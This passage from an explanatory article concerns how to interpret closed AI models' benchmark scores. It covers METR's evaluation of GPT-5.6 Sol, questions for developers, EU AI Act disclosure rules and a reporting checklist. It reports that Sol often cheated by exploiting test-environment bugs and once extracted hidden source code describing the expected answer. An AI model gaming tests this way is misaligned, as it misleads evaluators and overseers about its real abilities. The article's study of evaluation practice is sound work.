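That is a good answer to a researcher who picks a model from the top of a leaderboard, but it is less convincing when outsiders have verified a success and want to explain it. Gemini 3 Pro clearly outscored people on the imagery task, and no open-weight model in the study reached the human average. Explaining that result requires studying Gemini or waiting for an open model that can do the task. Waiting is sometimes reasonable, since DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after o1. But the four-month average lag comes from general measures of ability, and open models may take much longer to catch up on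 an unusual task.

### What METR could see

Companies can also give selected testers more access. In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version without the production safeguards. It also provided a setup guide for its Codex harness, answers to a questionnaire and access to the raw chain of thought.

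This kind of access could answer several questions that ordinary testers cannot. Raw reasoning may contain details that a summary would omit, such as a recalled answer or a figure drawn in text characters. Comparing the two versions can show whether a safeguard, rather than a lack of ability, caused a failure. A setup guide makes it less likely that an unsuitable harness will hide an ability, and a questionnaire can cover facts that no test would reveal.

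METR still could not settle on one figure for Sol's time horizon on software tasks. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
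| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They differ only in how METR treated the same cheating attempts, so more access to the model would not have reconciled them. Even a level 1 claim about Sol's time horizon therefore has to include the scoring rule. METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, but it based this judgment partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

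The access also required METR to work under a non-disclosure agreement and get the post approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so any absence of bad news in the post is weaker evidence that METR found none. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

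### Four questions for the developer

A developer could remove much of the ambiguity in a score without releasing any weights, by answering four questions.

| Question | What the answer would help settle |
|---|---|
| Which tools, including internal ones, could the system use on these items, and which did it use? | Whether a hidden calculator or search could explain the score |
| How many attempts did the system make in parallel, and how did it choose between them? | Whether the score reflects one attempt or the best of many |
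| Did any part of the system generate images, or draw with code or text? | Whether a model solved an imagery task without making pictures outside the network |
| Did the developer train the model on this benchmark's public items, or on items made to resemble them? | Whether the score measures skill at an unfamiliar kind of problem |

The wording should be exact. A company that answers "no tools" might mean only that the tester's request did not include any.

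Parallel attempts can make a large difference without leaving a trace in the answer. Suppose a model chooses the right one of two options 60% of the time on every question. If the system makes 15 independent attempts and returns the majority answer, its accuracy is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{15-k} \approx 79\%$$

The 79% is a fair score for the system, but someone who attributed it to a single line of reasoning would overrate the model.

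Companies can answer such questions when they choose to. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, which changes how readers should interpret the model's ARC-AGI-2 score.

Outsiders usually cannot verify developers' answers, but they can sometimes test them. For example, they can check a claim that a system had no calculator by giving it longer and longer multiplications. None of the four answers would justify a level 5 claim, because none describes what happens inside the network.

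### What companies disclose, and to whom

AI companies still disclose limited information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose a model's size or the sources of its training data. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. However, only nine indicators were unchanged and several had become stricter, so the size of the fall is hard to interpret.

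Twelve of the companies disclosed capability evaluation results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The index covers models from 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, so disclosure about current models may be better or worse.

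Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about its training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that open-weight developers outscored closed ones overall, but the open-weight developer DeepSeek received only 32 points.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document much more, mostly for regulators. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a company must give its technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Other companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of information. The public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training.

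The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the architecture, the number of parameters and the origin of the training data. For models with "systemic risk", a legal category aimed at the most capable models, developers must also document evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, explain how the system's software components fit together. That explanation could largely solve the credit assignment problem, but only for the regulators who receive it.

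A voluntary EU code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies who may receive each item. The AI Office can obtain a model's parameter count to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and companies building on the model get only a broad range. The form has no field for tools enabled, parallel attempts or benchmark-specific training.

The code's rules, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, require recipients to keep the information confidential. Companies that build on a model can ask for further details and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page has a form for customers to request the documentation, but the law doesn't give the same right to a researcher who only wants to explain a score.

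The public training summary could help a tester check for contamination. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary must list large public datasets, the period in which the company collected web data and the top 10% of the domains it scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. The tester could see whether the list includes a site that hosts the benchmark, or whether collection ended before the benchmark appeared. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies that fail to publish a summary up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

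In practice, the summaries have been too vague for such checks. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, reports that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, they had used. Even a complete list of domains would not show whether a model had been trained on a particular test item.

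By early December, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which AIAL could find none. GPT-6 Astra's summary earned a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR tested, was among the 46. OpenAI has published a summary for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and AIAL notes that Sol might not need its own if OpenAI built it on Luna and the two don't differ significantly.

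### A one-page reporting checklist

Someone publishing an explanation of a closed model's score can use this list to check that readers have what they need to judge it.

1. State the main claim in one sentence and give its level, from 1 to 5.
2. Give the exact model name, the app or API used, the dates of all runs and the results of any identity checks.
3. List the reasoning effort, temperature, output limits, prompts and harness version, and describe what the harness kept between turns.
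4. List the tools that were on, the tools that were off and those whose status is unknown.
5. Give the number of attempts per item, explain how the final answer was chosen and report any discarded runs.
6. Describe where the items came from, when they became public and whether the company could have seen them earlier. Publish them unless they must stay secret.
7. Explain the grading, including the chance level and the treatment of refusals, cheating and reasonable alternative answers.
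8. Give a margin of error that does not count repeated runs or near-identical items as independent.
9. List the rival explanations, what each predicted before the test and what the controls found.
10. Name the rivals that still fit the results.
11. Define the range of variants tested, and do not generalise beyond it.
12. Label any reasoning text as raw, summarised or requested afterwards.
13. If people took the test, describe any differences in their instructions, practice, notes and tools.
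14. Identify which findings come from open-weight stand-ins, and which predictions from them were checked on the closed model.
15. Disclose any special access, funding or right of the company to review the report. Include the questions put to the developer, the answers and the questions that went unanswered.
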